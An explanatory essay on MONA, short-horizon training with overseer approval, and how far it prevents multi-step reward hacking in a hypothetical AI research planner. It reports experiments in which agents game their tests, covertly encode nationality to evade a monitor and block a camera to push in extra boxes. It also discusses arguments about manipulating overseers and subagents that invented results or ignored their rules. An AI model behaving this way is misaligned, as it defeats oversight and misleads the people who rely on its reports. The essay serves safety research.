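Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about how well MONA performs when its training works perfectly. In the first, the approval for a step equals the reward that an optimal policy would collect after it. MONA then produces an optimal policy, even though it optimizes each step alone. In the second, the approval equals the reward that some expert would collect after the step. MONA's policy then does at least as well as the expert from every situation. If the policy chose the best single step and the expert then took over, the result would be at least as good as the expert's, because the expert's own step is among the options. A standard theorem shows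 that choosing this way at every step is also no worse than following the expert throughout.

In both results, doing well means getting a high measured reward. An overseer who only forecast the catalyst project's final score would rate C at 1.0, like the traders who bet on a pass, and MONA would reinforce C.

### Which incentives disappear

Farquhar and colleagues also prove a theorem about what an agent has an incentive to control. They use an existing definition, under which an agent has an incentive to control something if controlling it directly could bring the agent more reward. To find these incentives, they draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and look for a path from the agent's decision, through the thing in question, to a reward that counts for that decision.

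Under ordinary training, the planner's week-three proposal influences which test the laboratory chooses, and that choice affects the final score. Because the planner is rewarded for the score, it has an incentive to control the choice of test. With MONA, the proposal would have the same effect on the laboratory and the score, but the final score doesn't count as a reward for the week-three decision, so the planner no longer has that incentive.

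Theorem 3.1 generalizes this. Ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to control the present and all later situations and rewards, while MONA gives it an incentive to control only the present situation, the immediate reward and the approval it receives.

MONA also prevents later approvals from shaping earlier steps. Suppose the planner could write a flattering note in week three that would make the overseer more generous in week four. Ordinary training on the sum of the ratings could reinforce the note, but MONA would reinforce it only if the overseer rated it well in week three. The planner can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step, for example by overstating the evidence for a leak. The theorem does not remove that incentive, and the researchers rely on other methods to deal with it.

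The theorem describes what training rewards, which may differ from what the trained policy does. Filan also raised the researcher Richard Ngo's objection in his interview that an overseer with a wrong picture of the future can reward a long-run hack when rating a step. Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that short-sighted training rules out any particular class of hacks. A step that sets up a hack might earn a high rating for another reason, and the agent could then find the rest of the hack after taking that step. They consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks, because strategies that look good but turn out badly are hard to find by accident.

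### Horizons between one step and the whole project

A developer doesn't have to choose between one step and all of them. The optimization horizon, M, is the number of steps whose rewards can reinforce the present one, counting the present step itself. The M-step objective is

E[ rᴵ(s₁, a₁) + γ rᴵ(s₂, a₂) + … + γ^(M−1) rᴵ(s_M, a_M) + rᴬ(s_M, a_M) ].

With M = 1, this is the MONA objective. With M = T, it becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, because it includes every reward up to the end of the project and leaves no future steps for the overseer to approve. For values in between, the objective includes rewards from M steps, and the overseer's judgement covers the rest.

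This version follows how Farquhar and colleagues count M in their experiments. The formula in their preprint adds up M + 1 rewards and takes the approval from the next step, so it doesn't reduce exactly to MONA for any M. Anyone writing code from it should check the count first. Their gridworld experiments also add approval to every reward within the horizon instead of once at the end.

If the catalyst planner takes one step a week, changes the activity test in week three and gets the final score in week twelve, any fixed horizon M below ten keeps that score from directly reinforcing the change. Lowering the discount factor γ doesn't guarantee this, because the distant score still counts, though for less. With the ratings in the table, C scores higher than B whenever γ is above 0.75. At γ = 0.7, B scores higher, by 1.12 to 1.10, but a slightly larger payoff from the easier test would put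 C ahead.

When M is greater than 1, rewards beyond the horizon can still have an indirect effect. When M is 2, for example, the week-three step gets credit for what the planner earns in week four. But what the planner does in week four depends on training that gave week-four steps credit for rewards in week five, so the week-five reward can change which step looks best in week three. Farquhar and colleagues say this effect is hard to predict, though probably more benign than optimizing for the later rewards directly. AI researcher Neel Nanda found a subtle problem in their earlier descriptions of the method.

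A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable and gives it more room for multi-step hacks, but Farquhar and colleagues construct an exception. In a three-step decision problem, an agent with a horizon of one gets the best possible total, 91. An agent with a horizon of two gets −91 because it picks a path that looks better over two steps but loses badly on the third. Looking further ahead reliably raises the total only when the agent can see all the way to the end. A developer who gradually increases the horizon M therefore can't assume that each increase will improve the measured result, or that a small M is safe because a smaller one was.

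### Three experiments with the same rewards

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small tasks. In each comparison, they gave both kinds of agent the same rewards, including the step ratings, and changed only how far back training carried those rewards.

| Task | Agent | Length | Runs of each method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests, then code | Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024 | 2 steps | 10 |
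| Summarizing a loan application, then deciding on it | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2 steps | 5 |
| Camera Dropbox | Small neural network | Up to 50 steps | 10 |

In the programming task, the agent gets a problem in plain language, such as sorting a list. It first writes ten tests, each pairing an input with the expected output, and then writes the program. A second language model rates the tests from 0 to 1. It is instructed to check whether the inputs are valid and the outputs correct, but not whether the tests cover the whole problem. The program's reward is the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length. The task represents work where people rely partly on an AI system to define success, as the catalyst laboratory does if its planner can propose a new activity test.

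The language model was already good at problems like these, which left training little to improve. The researchers therefore told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They say this probably subtly changed how it explored and learned. They trained it on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and used separate high-quality tests to measure whether its programs worked.

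Both agents began to make fewer obvious mistakes after 300 to 400 training steps. At about step 500, the ordinary agent was hacking its reward. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The tests were correct and the program passed them all. The length penalty was 0.002 per character, so leaving out the sorting increased the agent's reward by 0.016. Later in training, it settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

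The MONA agent sorted the list. It earned less of the measured reward than the ordinary agent but did better on the separate tests. The researchers confirmed that both agents had tried multi-step hacks during training, so a failure to discover them can't explain MONA's better result.

In the loan task, an agent given ordinary training learned to covertly encode the applicant's nationality in its summary and use it in the decision. Its average reward rose above 0.4, the most an agent can earn without using nationality, and its summaries almost never triggered the monitor that checked for mentions of nationality. Changing only the nationality in the applications sharply lowered the ordinarily trained agent's performance but barely affected the MONA agent, which earned about 0.4.

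In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that the agent received more reward for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still left nationality out of the summary and used it covertly. They suspect that the language model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. If so, the monitor's penalty didn't cause the concealment, and removing the penalty alone wouldn't have prevented it.

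The researchers used Camera Dropbox to test longer sequences. The agent moves around a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. Its designers want it to push only one box into the hole, but it can push in both if it blocks a camera. It gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each step. A second box is therefore worth up to 100 extra steps, and an episode lasts at most 50, so blocking the camera increases the agent's total reward whenever it has time to do that and push in both boxes.

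For their main tests, the researchers calculated the exact best action in each position by working backwards from the end. Stopping this calculation after M rounds gave an agent with horizon M. They took the approval from a policy that pushes in one box and stops. With a horizon of one, the agent did as the designers intended. As the horizon grew, it became more likely to block the camera.

They repeated the comparison with a neural network trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. In Heath's comparison of rating sources, the reward-hacking rates of 91.5% under ordinary training and 0% under MONA with exact approval came from these runs.

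In another test, the researchers started from a policy that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed this behaviour in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. They ran the test three times with similar results and plotted the best run. A method can avoid a hack just by keeping the agent from discovering it, but this agent began with the hack, so MONA must have changed what training rewarded.

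Without the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. In this gridworld, at least, the approval enabled the agent to plan with a short horizon, and the short horizon was the main safeguard against the camera hack. A developer also needs ratings that favour useful work, which shortening the horizon doesn't provide.

### The rater in the programming task

Filan questioned why MONA worked in the programming task. Ten copies of an easy, correct test should get full marks from a rater that considers only correctness, so MONA would give the agent no reason to avoid writing them. The agent could then earn full marks for a trivial program too.

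Lindner replied that even with such a rater, he wouldn't expect the agent to start writing trivial tests, because it doesn't tend to write them at first and nothing in the training would push it towards them. Filan found this less obvious, since trivial tests are the shortest and simplest to write. Lindner then said he thought the main reason was that the rater probably scores thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions are about correctness. He said the researchers had not run an experiment that rewarded correctness alone.

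Farquhar and colleagues printed the rater's instructions in full, and the wording gives some support to that explanation. The rater is told to average the tests' marks, which are based on validity and correctness, but the result is described as the "overall quality and effectiveness" of the tests. A language model could well read that phrase as a reason to mark down ten copies of the same test.

Lindner defended the rater as a fair model of a human overseer, who can't judge tests perfectly but would find ten identical ones odd. He also pointed out that the ordinary agent had the same rater and hacked anyway. That is good evidence that the difference in training caused the difference in behaviour, but it doesn't show what MONA would do with a rater that really was indifferent between the two kinds of test.

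The reward weights help to explain how one mild preference could have such different effects. The researchers gave the test-writing reward a tenth of the weight of the code reward. Suppose the rater took off 0.2 for ten identical tests. Under ordinary training, that would lower the agent's total reward by 0.02, which it could easily recover by writing a program that passed. Under MONA, the code reward could not make up for the loss, so even a small preference would be enough to discourage identical tests.

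If the catalyst overseer's scale is so coarse that B and C both get seven out of ten, though, training won't teach the planner to prefer B. Its choice may then depend on what it was inclined to try first. The camera experiment that started from a hacking policy didn't test this case, because its exact approval favoured the intended behaviour.

### How far the results extend

The language-model tasks have only two steps each. They show that ordinary training can teach a model to use its first step to set up its second, and that MONA can remove the reward for doing so. A research project has hundreds of steps, and its record may grow too long or complicated for the overseer to follow. Camera Dropbox takes more steps than the language-model tasks, but its board is small enough for the researchers to calculate the intended behaviour exactly. Neither kind of task required a planner to choose among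 research questions or revise a plan after surprising results.

Farquhar and colleagues also report an inconclusive experiment. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was guaranteed to value the item more in half of them. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to keep them competing. The agents sometimes tried to coordinate, and hid information about their limits in their opening bids. But under ordinary training they went back to competing, just as they did under MONA. Ordinary training therefore produced no stable hack, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA prevents one. The researchers attribute this to the learning setup, which had two agents changing at once and much longer episodes.

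Farquhar and colleagues published the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025 and released the code for Camera Dropbox. Heath made that code easier to run and reproduced its exact calculations, but he did not rerun the PPO comparison at full length or repeat the programming or loan tasks. Anyone who wants to repeat those two tasks will have to rebuild part of the training system, because the original uses proprietary details that the researchers could not share.

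### When to use it

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the AI systems of early 2025. MONA reduces performance somewhat, since an agent that doesn't train on the total reward will almost by definition collect less of it. They judged that those systems could do only limited harm and that developers could still notice and correct most bad behaviour. They recommended improving monitoring first. They introduced MONA early so that people could study its drawbacks before more capable systems made it necessary.

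Developers who rely on correction need more than a good monitor. According to Farquhar and colleagues, they have to notice that something is wrong, find a fix that doesn't break the agent, and be able to replace the agent before serious damage occurs. The researchers expect this to get harder as agents become more capable, especially if agents can copy themselves or resist replacement.

Using a monitor's warnings as a training signal can teach an agent to hide its misbehavior. The researchers imagine an agent that earns money using a computer and discovers that it can send malicious software by email. If a scanner catches the software and developers train the agent against the scanner with ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent may learn to disguise the software instead of giving up the scheme. The researchers compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves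 the resistant bacteria to multiply.

They argue that a MONA agent wouldn't learn the disguise, because disguising the software would not make it seem more useful to the overseer. That depends on how the developers use the scanner. If its verdict is part of the reward for the step in which the agent disguises and sends the software, the disguise raises that step's reward, and MONA does nothing to discourage it. The developers would have to keep the scanner's verdict out of that reward or use another method to catch the hack.

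Even for weaker systems, Farquhar and colleagues make an exception where a developer can't tolerate even rare, hidden failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. They also advise against training over the full horizon with a monitor-like reward unless the developer can accept hidden reasoning. The catalyst laboratory might reasonably train its planner on the final score if another team controls the activity test and watches for tampering. If the planner can influence the test, the score is no longer an independent check on its work, and the case for MONA is stronger.

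## Keeping a long project coherent

MONA removes the catalyst planner's reason to set up an easy pass, but also one reason to do work in week three that will be useful in week twelve. The overseer's ratings therefore have to make the steps add up to a project.

### Whether good steps add up

Christiano argued in 2014 that individually approved steps can add up to a coherent course of action. If the human overseer, Hugh, judges consistently, a planner that always takes the step he rates highest should end up on a course he would endorse, much as a machine that always takes the best step for increasing some quantity X ends up with a lot of X. Christiano was writing about the small decisions inside an agent's reasoning, but the argument applies equally to weeks of laboratory work.

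Choosing the best step at each point keeps a long project coherent only if "best" takes account of the work still to come. A laboratory that always ran whichever measurement would teach it most that day could spend twelve weeks on quick measurements and never build the equipment for a decisive one. The overseer therefore has to rate a step by where it leads, which depends on what work she expects to follow.

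The proof by Farquhar and colleagues that MONA does at least as well as an expert assumes that the same expert's future rewards set the approval at every step. Suppose the overseer imagines the project continuing one way in week three and another way in week four. The proof then doesn't apply, even if each rating is accurate for the future she has in mind. For Christiano's argument to work, the overseer needs sensible values, and she also has to base her ratings on the same expected course of work from week to week, unless she has a good reason to change it.

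Much of this consistency can come from the overseer's own view of the project. Christiano remarked that when he wonders what part of a program should do next, he often starts from the end result he wants. An overseer can do the same, so the project's aim still guides the work even though training doesn't reward the planner for reaching it. But she will forget things, and in a long project someone else may take over. Whoever rates the proposals therefore needs to see the project record with each one and take the commitments in that record into account.

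### Twelve steps and three treatments

Suppose a laboratory has twelve steps left and wants to test three treatments for a catalyst: heating it, coating it and mixing in an additive. Each test takes four consecutive steps, in which the workers prepare a sample, age it, measure it and repeat the measurement. If they stop partway, the sample reacts with the air and they have to start again.

One overseer, Nadia, favours the newest idea. After three steps she knows the faults of the treatment the workers are testing, while the next treatment still looks promising because nobody has tried it. So every three steps she rates switching treatments highest. Another overseer, Ruth, reads the record before she rates anything. At step 4 she sees from it that the heating test needs one more step and that stopping now would ruin the sample.

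| Treatment | Steps under Nadia | Result | Steps under Ruth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | 1–3, then 10–12 with a new sample | Unfinished | 1–4 | Finished |
| Coating | 4–6 | Unfinished | 5–8 | Finished |
| Additive | 7–9 | Unfinished | 9–12 | Finished |

Each of Nadia's ratings looks sensible on its own. When she approves the coating at step 4, she expects the workers to finish it, but they don't because she changes her mind again at step 7. Her forecasts are wrong because she doesn't account for her own later ratings.

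Ruth can work out how many treatments the workers would lose by switching at step 4. Nine steps remain, including that one. If the workers use it to finish the heating test, the other eight are exactly enough for the other two treatments. If they switch, the nine steps will cover only two treatments, even if nobody switches again. Even a very promising coating doesn't justify switching, because the workers will test it either way. Ruth would switch if an early measurement showed that heating destroys the catalyst, or if the coating material were about to expire.

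MONA would not correct Nadia's mistake. A planner trained on her ratings would learn to propose the switches, because MONA doesn't use the later reward for finishing a test to train the step at which the workers abandoned it. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the number of finished tests would discourage switching, so in this example it would keep the project more coherent than training on Nadia's ratings would. Training on approval would do equally well only if the overseer rated as Ruth does.

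### Steps that pay off only later

Ruth's method also has to allow for steps that produce no results themselves but make later results possible. In *Capability-Gated Planning*, Hassoon and Dredze (2026) studied what happens when a planner scores experiments by the information they will soon provide. Such a score leaves out anything beyond a fixed number of steps, unlike the overseer's rating in MONA.

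The basic problem has one yes-or-no question and two ways to answer it. The planner can repeat an easy but unreliable measurement, or build a precise instrument in several stages and use it once. Building the instrument gives no information about the answer. Suppose each easy measurement takes 1 unit of effort and is right 55% of the time. Reaching 95% confidence would then take about 136 measurements, and so 136 units of effort, on average. If the instrument takes three stages of 5 units each to build and 1 more unit to use, the total is 16 units.

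A planner that looks two steps ahead and values only information will never start building. Within those two steps, the first stage costs 5 units and yields no information, so even a very weak measurement scores higher. Looking further ahead would solve this case, but Hassoon and Dredze prove that for any fixed lookahead, there are problems with longer chains of stages on which the planner spends arbitrarily many times more than it needs to. Their planner avoids this by adding to its score an estimate of the cost of the missing equipment and the experiments that follow.

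An overseer can also avoid this failure if she can see what the instrument is for. The proof covers only scores calculated from information within the lookahead, and Hassoon and Dredze note that a language model's score may instead reflect a preference for building future capabilities. A human rating can also reflect that preference. But an overseer who judges every proposal by what the project will learn that week would keep it on cheap measurements. How often this matters in practice is unknown. Hassoon and Dredze designed their problems to expose the failure, and they don't claim that real science often involves long chains of construction.

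### Writing a useful record

Ruth could rate well because someone had written down how far the heating test had got. MONA doesn't automatically train a planner to keep such records.

Filan raised this difficulty about the loan experiment, where the agent had to decide from its own summary of each application. MONA never rewarded the agent for putting useful facts in the summary, so he asked why its decisions were any good. Lindner thought the agent was probably inclined to include those facts anyway. Each application had perhaps five to ten relevant facts, and the researchers didn't limit the summary's length, so the agent could easily include them all.

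A planner can't repeat the whole record of a twelve-week project in notes that anyone could read, so it has to choose what to keep. Only the overseer's rating of the notes can teach it to keep what will matter in week nine. For each open line of work, the overseer should look for how far the workers have got, what they would lose by stopping, why the project took it up, and what result would justify dropping it.

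### From an impurity to a leak

The last of those matters most when the project's aim turns out to be wrong. Suppose the catalyst laboratory began with the idea that an impurity in the gas was poisoning the catalyst. The recorded aim is "identify the impurity", and the workers have spent three weeks testing gas from different suppliers.

A worker may be the first to see the problem. Its subtask is to measure one sample, but it also reports that the pressure in the closed cell fell overnight. The worker doesn't have to know what this means, as long as the report form has room for observations that nobody asked for. If the form had fields only for activity and impurity level, the observation would have been lost.

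The planner reads the report alongside the record, which shows activity falling even with the purest gas. It proposes filling the empty cell with an inert gas and logging the pressure for a day. It notes that this would delay the next impurity measurement by a day and wouldn't spoil any samples. The overseer can approve without believing there is a leak, because he can see that a leak would make further impurity measurements in the same cell worthless.

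The pressure falls during the leak test, and the planner proposes changing the aim. The overseer rates this proposal separately, because approving the test did not commit him to ruling out the impurity. A small leak might explain only part of the lost activity, so he approves only repairing the cell and finding out how much of the loss remains.

The planner then records the new aim, the evidence for it and the date. It marks the earlier activity measurements as unreliable but doesn't delete them. It also notes that nobody has ruled out an impurity, and that the workers should look for one again if activity still falls in the repaired cell. Without that note, a reader in week six might conclude that the laboratory had disproved the impurity explanation, or might restart the search without knowing why it stopped.

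Christiano counted this kind of flexibility among the advantages of approval. People can judge the options when an unforeseen situation arises, so they don't have to decide in advance how the system should respond.

A planner with fixed subgoals would handle the leak worse. Suppose its developers gave it the subgoal "identify the impurity" in week one, and it judged every step by progress towards that. The leak test would score poorly, since it identifies no impurity. The planner would keep testing gases, and with measurements this unreliable it might well find an impurity that seemed to fit. But it would have no trouble with the twelve steps and three treatments, because it would finish all three tests without anyone having to remember the unfinished ones. Fixed subgoals suit work whose parts people can list beforehand and whose aims are unlikely to change.

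An approval-directed planner can also have subgoals, as long as the overseer can revise them. Such subgoals are entries in the record that the overseer consults. However, a planner that has followed these entries for months might start to pursue them for their own sake, so developers would have to test for this.

### What the overseer's limits cost

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, warns that a naive version of short-sighted training might produce agents unable to plan for the long term. Approval restores long-term planning, but only for steps whose purpose the overseer can see, so even a consistent overseer with a good record will reject some steps that would have worked.

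AlphaGo's 37th move is the usual example of what this approach would lose, but Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that it is a good one. When Lee Sedol returned to the table and saw the move, he thought hard about it instead of dismissing it. Commentators found it unusual but seemed to understand the idea once they saw it. Strong players may not have known it was the best move, but Filan doesn't think they took it for a blunder. He thinks a top professional in 2016 might have rated it well, though a good amateur would not have.

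Filan's better examples are moves by Go programs that overturned some of what players thought they knew about openings. People saw the value of these moves only after following the game for another ten moves or so. That is a small part of a game that typically lasts about 200 moves, so an overseer who can explore what follows a proposed step could approve many moves that look wrong at first sight. Filan suggested training a Go program on approval from a model of a good amateur's judgement, to see how far it could surpass the amateur. The final score in Go is exactly what people want, so the experiment would measure how much playing strength a program loses by training on approval instead of the score.

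The MONA experiments hardly measure this trade-off, because the reward was flawed in all three tasks. Lindner therefore said that the trade-off barely shows up in their results, unless one takes the measured reward as the standard. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers did vary the quality of the approval by adding random errors to it. With larger errors, the agent needed a longer optimization horizon to do well, but even with large errors, some horizon produced good performance without the camera hack.

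Lindner was optimistic about training agents to do research. He told Filan that he finds it much easier to judge research proposals than to come up with them. When he advises students, he often sees a proposal he would never have thought of and thinks someone should definitely do it. He concluded that his feedback might train an agent to be much better at research than he is, and that feedback from better researchers could improve the agent further.

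His students, though, aren't trained to maximize his ratings, and even a proposal made in good faith can look better than it is. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) compared reviewers' scores for research ideas from language models and human experts before and after people carried out the ideas. According to a summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the average effectiveness score fell from 6.00 to 4.13 for the language models' ideas and from 4.83 to 4.78 for the human ideas. The language models' ideas lost their early lead, though the final difference isn't statistically significant when each idea counts once.

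The people running the projects changed only details of the experiments, about three per project, so their changes hadn't spoiled the ideas. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* attributes much of the fall to what the reviewers could consider. Before execution, they often assumed that a method would work and rarely looked closely at the experimental design. Afterwards, they could examine the results.

The overseer of an approval-directed planner also rates proposals before seeing results, so she may be similarly overoptimistic. If she overrates every proposal by the same amount, their order doesn't change and the planner still chooses correctly. But it may choose the wrong one if she overrates some more than others. Smaller steps help because she can approve a quick test of an idea and rate the next step once she knows the result, whereas the reviewers in the study had to score a whole project at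 once.

### How much direction long AI projects need

AI systems already carry out projects that last for days, and some divide the work between a planner and workers. The systems described below can show where long projects tend to lose coherence and how much people still intervene. Because they were not built as approval-directed planners, they can't show whether step-by-step approval would keep a project coherent.

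OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that coding agents inside the company can now carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People also still set the research priorities and decided which ideas to pursue.

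These are OpenAI's own preliminary figures, and an AI classifier labeled which tasks had succeeded. The report doesn't distinguish correcting the agent's direction from making a small technical fix. According to the report, high-level planning also makes up a minimal share of the text agents produce. That is weak evidence of how much they plan, because a one-sentence decision to abandon a line of work may be followed by thousands of lines of code. By March 2028, OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions with less human supervision.

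The demand on people's attention is also growing. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. If people had to rate one step for each hour of agent time, each person would make about 25 ratings a day on top of any other work.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) look more closely at a project run with almost no direction. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an AI agent, which could delegate work to subagents and keep a research log. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to run the model, plus separate computing time for experiments. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and aimed to write a paper good enough for a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results.

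The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments. The researchers found five cases in which a subagent had invented or misreported results, and the planning agent caught all five. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Unlike Nadia, each agent failed by settling on a direction too early and sticking to it. One had planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It got some positive results from the first, ignored the others and stopped exploring after five hours. The other was looking for a way to detect when a prediction model is given data unlike the data it was built for. It tried six approaches and dismissed them all within fourteen hours, based on small experiments. It spent the remaining time, more than 100 hours, on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

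The agents backtracked on details, repeating experiments and adding checks. Neither went back to the original question and started again, although each could have given the problem to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts. AI reviewers found many of the faults in the drafts that human reviewers later found, and an internal reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues had also set rules about how long to explore, which the agents acknowledged early on but later ignored.

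A second run of the detector question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was closer to Nadia's pattern. The agent spent most of its money going from one hypothesis to another and began a larger test of one only when little money was left. It used up its budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours of its allotted time remaining.

All these agents had an explicit final goal, a written record and frequent criticism, and their projects still went wrong. They were given the goal in instructions rather than trained on the project's result, so the runs don't show how well an outcome-directed planner would do. They do suggest that a record and a critic aren't enough if the planner can ignore both. In approval-directed planning, the overseer's rating determines what happens next, so the overseer could have stopped the first agent from ending its exploration after five hours. But the overseer would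 have had to recognize the mistake at the time and see a better step among the proposals.

Kirgis and colleagues studied only two research questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. The agents also had to produce a paper whatever they found, which may have pushed the detector project towards its negative conclusion. An overseer who can approve "stop here and report that we have no answer" removes that pressure.

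## Checking whether the planner is pursuing long-run goals

A system is goal-directed if it chooses actions because they bring about some later state, and finds new routes to that state when the old ones are blocked. The catalyst project as a whole fits this description, because when the impurity explanation failed, the project turned to the leak and kept looking for a cause. This doesn't show that the planner was goal-directed, since it only had to propose steps the overseer would rate well.

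Who can change a project's direction depends on where that direction comes from. If it comes from the overseer, the project changes course when she does. A planner with an aim of its own might keep pursuing that aim after she has dropped it, and might choose steps to influence her later decisions. Anyone checking a planner can look for the source of the direction in four places: the overseer's foresight, the process that predicts her ratings, the project record together with the loop that acts on it, and dispositions the model had before it was trained on approval.

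### The overseer's foresight

Most of the direction should come from the overseer. This is harmless if, for example, she approves a leak test because she can see that a leak would spoil the measurements. She can give her reasons, and the proposals change if she changes her mind. It becomes worrying when she rates steps by imagined results whose causes she can't follow, since training may then reward the planner for arranging those results.

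In 2020, Richard Ngo used this point to argue against short-sighted training. He distinguished how developers train a system from how the system thinks. An overseer who rates a step by where it leads has to imagine later steps, and a planner that thinks far ahead will be better at finding steps she rates highly. If her ratings perfectly predicted long-run reward, a planner trained on them would have to work out the same long-run values as one trained on the reward itself.

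His example is an AI system that writes bestselling novels. Its developers let it write only one paragraph at a time, so that it has no reason to manipulate anyone over many paragraphs. Suppose it plans a good novel that also contains propaganda in favour of AI. The supervisor sees only the first paragraph, but she predicts the rest in order to judge it. If she predicts well, she in effect reads the propaganda, is influenced by it and rates the first paragraph a little higher. Training then reinforces the planning that produced that paragraph, even though the planning received no reward from later paragraphs.

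The supervisor might predict the novel only in outline, too roughly for the propaganda to affect her. Ngo replied that in that case she couldn't reward other plans that depend on details. To reward making nuts and bolts now, someone supervising the construction of a rocket has to foresee which ones it will need months later. He thought it unlikely that she could foresee enough detail to supervise the rocket but too little to recreate the novel's manipulation.

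This dilemma is weaker for the catalyst planner. Its overseer can see why a leak test is worth a day without imagining what the project will look like in week nine, and she will have the result before she rates the next step. Ngo said his arguments apply less to systems that only propose high-level ideas, such as scientific theories. They would apply more if the planner were designing a complicated instrument whose parts made sense only together.

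Ngo also gave a formal argument. Let R(s, a) be the overseer's rating of step a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. Now define a reward

r(s, a, s′) = R(s, a) − γ max R(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the steps a′ available next. A planner that maximizes the discounted sum of this reward over the whole project will choose exactly the steps with the highest immediate ratings. Every short-sighted training setup therefore has a far-sighted equivalent, and Ngo concluded that short-sightedness in training doesn't by itself rule out dangerous long-run behaviour.

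For example, suppose three weeks remain, γ is 1, and the best available ratings are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6. The formula then gives rewards of −0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, which add up to 0.7, this week's rating. If the planner instead takes a step rated 0.4 that raises next week's best rating to 1.0, the rewards are −0.6, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 0.4, again this week's rating. The constructed reward deducts exactly what the planner would gain by raising later ratings. The planner can therefore be correctly described as far-sighted, but this gives it no reason to influence the overseer's later judgement.

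Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected that the equivalence proves too much. A system that scores its options with random numbers and takes the highest also maximizes some reward of this kind, and nobody expects it to seek power. Instrumental subgoals are aims that help with almost any final goal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. Turner thought they require a very particular kind of policy. He claimed that selecting a policy to maximize a signal reliably produces these subgoals, and that they are vanishingly unlikely otherwise. A planner that does whatever a rating predictor recommends at each step has not gone through that selection. If the predictor is somewhat wrong, the planner should become worse at its job without turning against anyone. It would become dangerous only if many more or less separate ratings were wrong in ways that fit together.

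Ngo denied that the ratings are separate. The same overseer judges whether each step will help the project, so if she overvalues, say, controlling more laboratory equipment, she will do so every time. Turner then said that he had been thinking about how a system reasons, while Ngo was writing about how people train it. Turner's claim is therefore most convincing for a planner that looks up predicted ratings. But training on approval selects a policy to maximize a signal, even if the signal covers one step at a time.

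Rohin Shah, who later helped to develop MONA, accepted that short-sighted training need not produce short-sighted thinking. He still defended such training, arguing that a small error in a long-run reward can make a catastrophic plan score well. A small error in approval rarely will, he argued, because a person who sees a system trying to seize power will disapprove of that step.

When Filan put Ngo's objection to Lindner in their interview, Lindner granted that a scheming policy might earn the best possible ratings, but he thought training was unlikely to find it. Training makes small changes to the existing policy and keeps those that earn more approval. In Ngo's story, the system has planned the propaganda before the supervisor rates anything. Training would have to reach that point through small changes, each earning approval on its own.

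Filan replied with a case in which it could. An AI system makes chemicals, one of which is mildly intoxicating. The overseer imagines trying it, feeling pleasantly woozy and giving a thumbs up. She takes the imagined thumbs up as a good sign and approves of the chemical now. A slightly stronger version earns slightly more approval, so local training pressure pushes the system toward stronger and stronger versions.

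Filan called the story unrealistic, and it does require the overseer to make the mistake of treating her own future approval as evidence that the chemical is good. Lindner said that in such a case the final outcome has influenced the rating. He also thought that someone who watched a simulation of herself taking the chemical and then approving of it would be more suspicious than someone who had already taken it. The danger is greatest for an overseer who foresees the good result but not the bad path to it. The catalyst overseer can at least avoid the mistake in the story by never counting "I will probably rate the next step highly" as a reason to approve this one.

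### The process that predicts her ratings

A planner that works by prediction has to estimate what the overseer would say about the leak test. Christiano worried in 2014 that this step could introduce goals. Arthur, his approval-directed agent, might carry out a calculation because it will help him predict the ratings of Hugh, his overseer, in which case Arthur has an internal goal after all.

That goal is harmless if it covers only the present estimate. The predictor uses what the overseer knows about leaks to produce a number, then stops. It would be worrying if the predictor worked towards accuracy over the whole project, since it could then become more accurate by making the overseer more predictable. It might steer the planner towards dull repeat measurements that she always rates six out of ten. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a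 similar problem with models trained to imitate a person who consults them. A model that optimized for later consequences might give the person simpler and less useful answers to make the person's own answers easier to predict.

Christiano's solution was internal approval-direction, which extends approval to the planner's own thinking. He also proposed this as a defence against exploiting errors in the ratings. Arthur would carry out a calculation because Hugh would rate that decision highly, and would look for ways to make Hugh predictable only if Hugh approved of the search.

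The obvious objection is that every check on a calculation is another calculation that needs approval. The same regress limits how small an approved step can be. Christiano's answer was that at some level the system follows a rule of thumb, which someone may have chosen because it leads to approved actions.

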